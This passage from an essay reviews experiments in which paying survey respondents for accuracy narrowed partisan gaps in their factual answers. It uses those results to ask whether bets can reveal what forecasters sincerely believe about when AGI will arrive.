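John Bullock, Alan Gerber, Seth Hill and Gregory Huber tested this in *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics* (2015). In their first experiment, some participants received no reward, while others got a better chance of winning a gift card with each correct answer. This incentive reduced the gap between the parties' answers by about 55%. In the second experiment, run with online workers, small payments for each correct answer reduced the gap by about 60%. When the researchers also paid a smaller amount for answering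 "don't know", it shrank by about 80%. Evidently, many people had given their party's answer because they didn't know the correct one.

In *You Cannot Be Serious* (2015), Markus Prior, Gaurav Sood and Kabir Khanna asked nationally representative samples about economic conditions. They paid some participants for correct answers and showed others a message asking them to be accurate. Both the payment and the message significantly reduced the partisan differences in people's answers. Since the message alone had an effect, part of the insincerity came from people treating a factual question as a request for an opinion. A forecaster who tells an interviewer that AGI is coming "in a few years" may be doing the same, and asking for a considered probability might correct that without any stake.

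Later studies attribute more wrong answers to sincere belief. In *Telling the Truth about Believing the Lies?* (2018), Adam Berinsky tried in several experiments to discourage people from endorsing political rumours just to express their feelings. He asked Republicans whether Barack Obama was a Muslim and Democrats whether members of the government had known about the September 11 attacks in advance. Very few answers changed, so most people who endorsed the rumours seemed to believe them. In *Partisan Gaps in Political Information and Information-Seeking Behavior* (2021), Erik Peterson and Shanto Iyengar found that substantial partisan gaps remained even when they paid participants for correct answers. They concluded that partisans choose sources that suit their views and sincerely adopt false beliefs that flatter their party.

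Critics also question whether a paid answer reflects a belief. Someone who distrusts official unemployment figures might still give the official number when paid for accuracy, because they expect the researcher to mark it correct. In that case their unpaid answer was the sincere one, and the payment led them to repeat the researcher's view. Bets on AGI have the same weakness whenever a judge decides the outcome. A forecaster convinced that AGI already exists could sensibly bet that it doesn't, if he expects the judge to disagree with him.

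These surveys paid little, but participants also gained little from cheering for their party. Suppose a Republican is 80% sure that the answer favouring Democrats is correct, and a researcher offers $1 for getting it right. Giving the Republican answer instead costs 60 cents on average. If the payment persuades the participant to give the answer they believe, the pleasure of cheering was worth less than 60 cents. The newsletter writer in the first example would gain $4,000 by appearing to believe in early AGI, more than six thousand times as much. Survey participants also had no audience, as in the experiment with Harold Camping's followers, and the researchers already knew the answers, so nobody had to wait years or argue about definitions. The results suggest that small payments could remove casual exaggeration when people answer an AGI survey in private, but they give no reason to expect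 the same of a fundraiser who bets in public.

The researchers closed more of the gap by paying people to answer "don't know", but a public challenge offers no such payment. A commentator who has announced 2030 as the date for AGI but privately has no idea can accept the bet, refuse it or ignore it. Refusing comes closest to admitting ignorance, but the challenger will probably call it dishonest.
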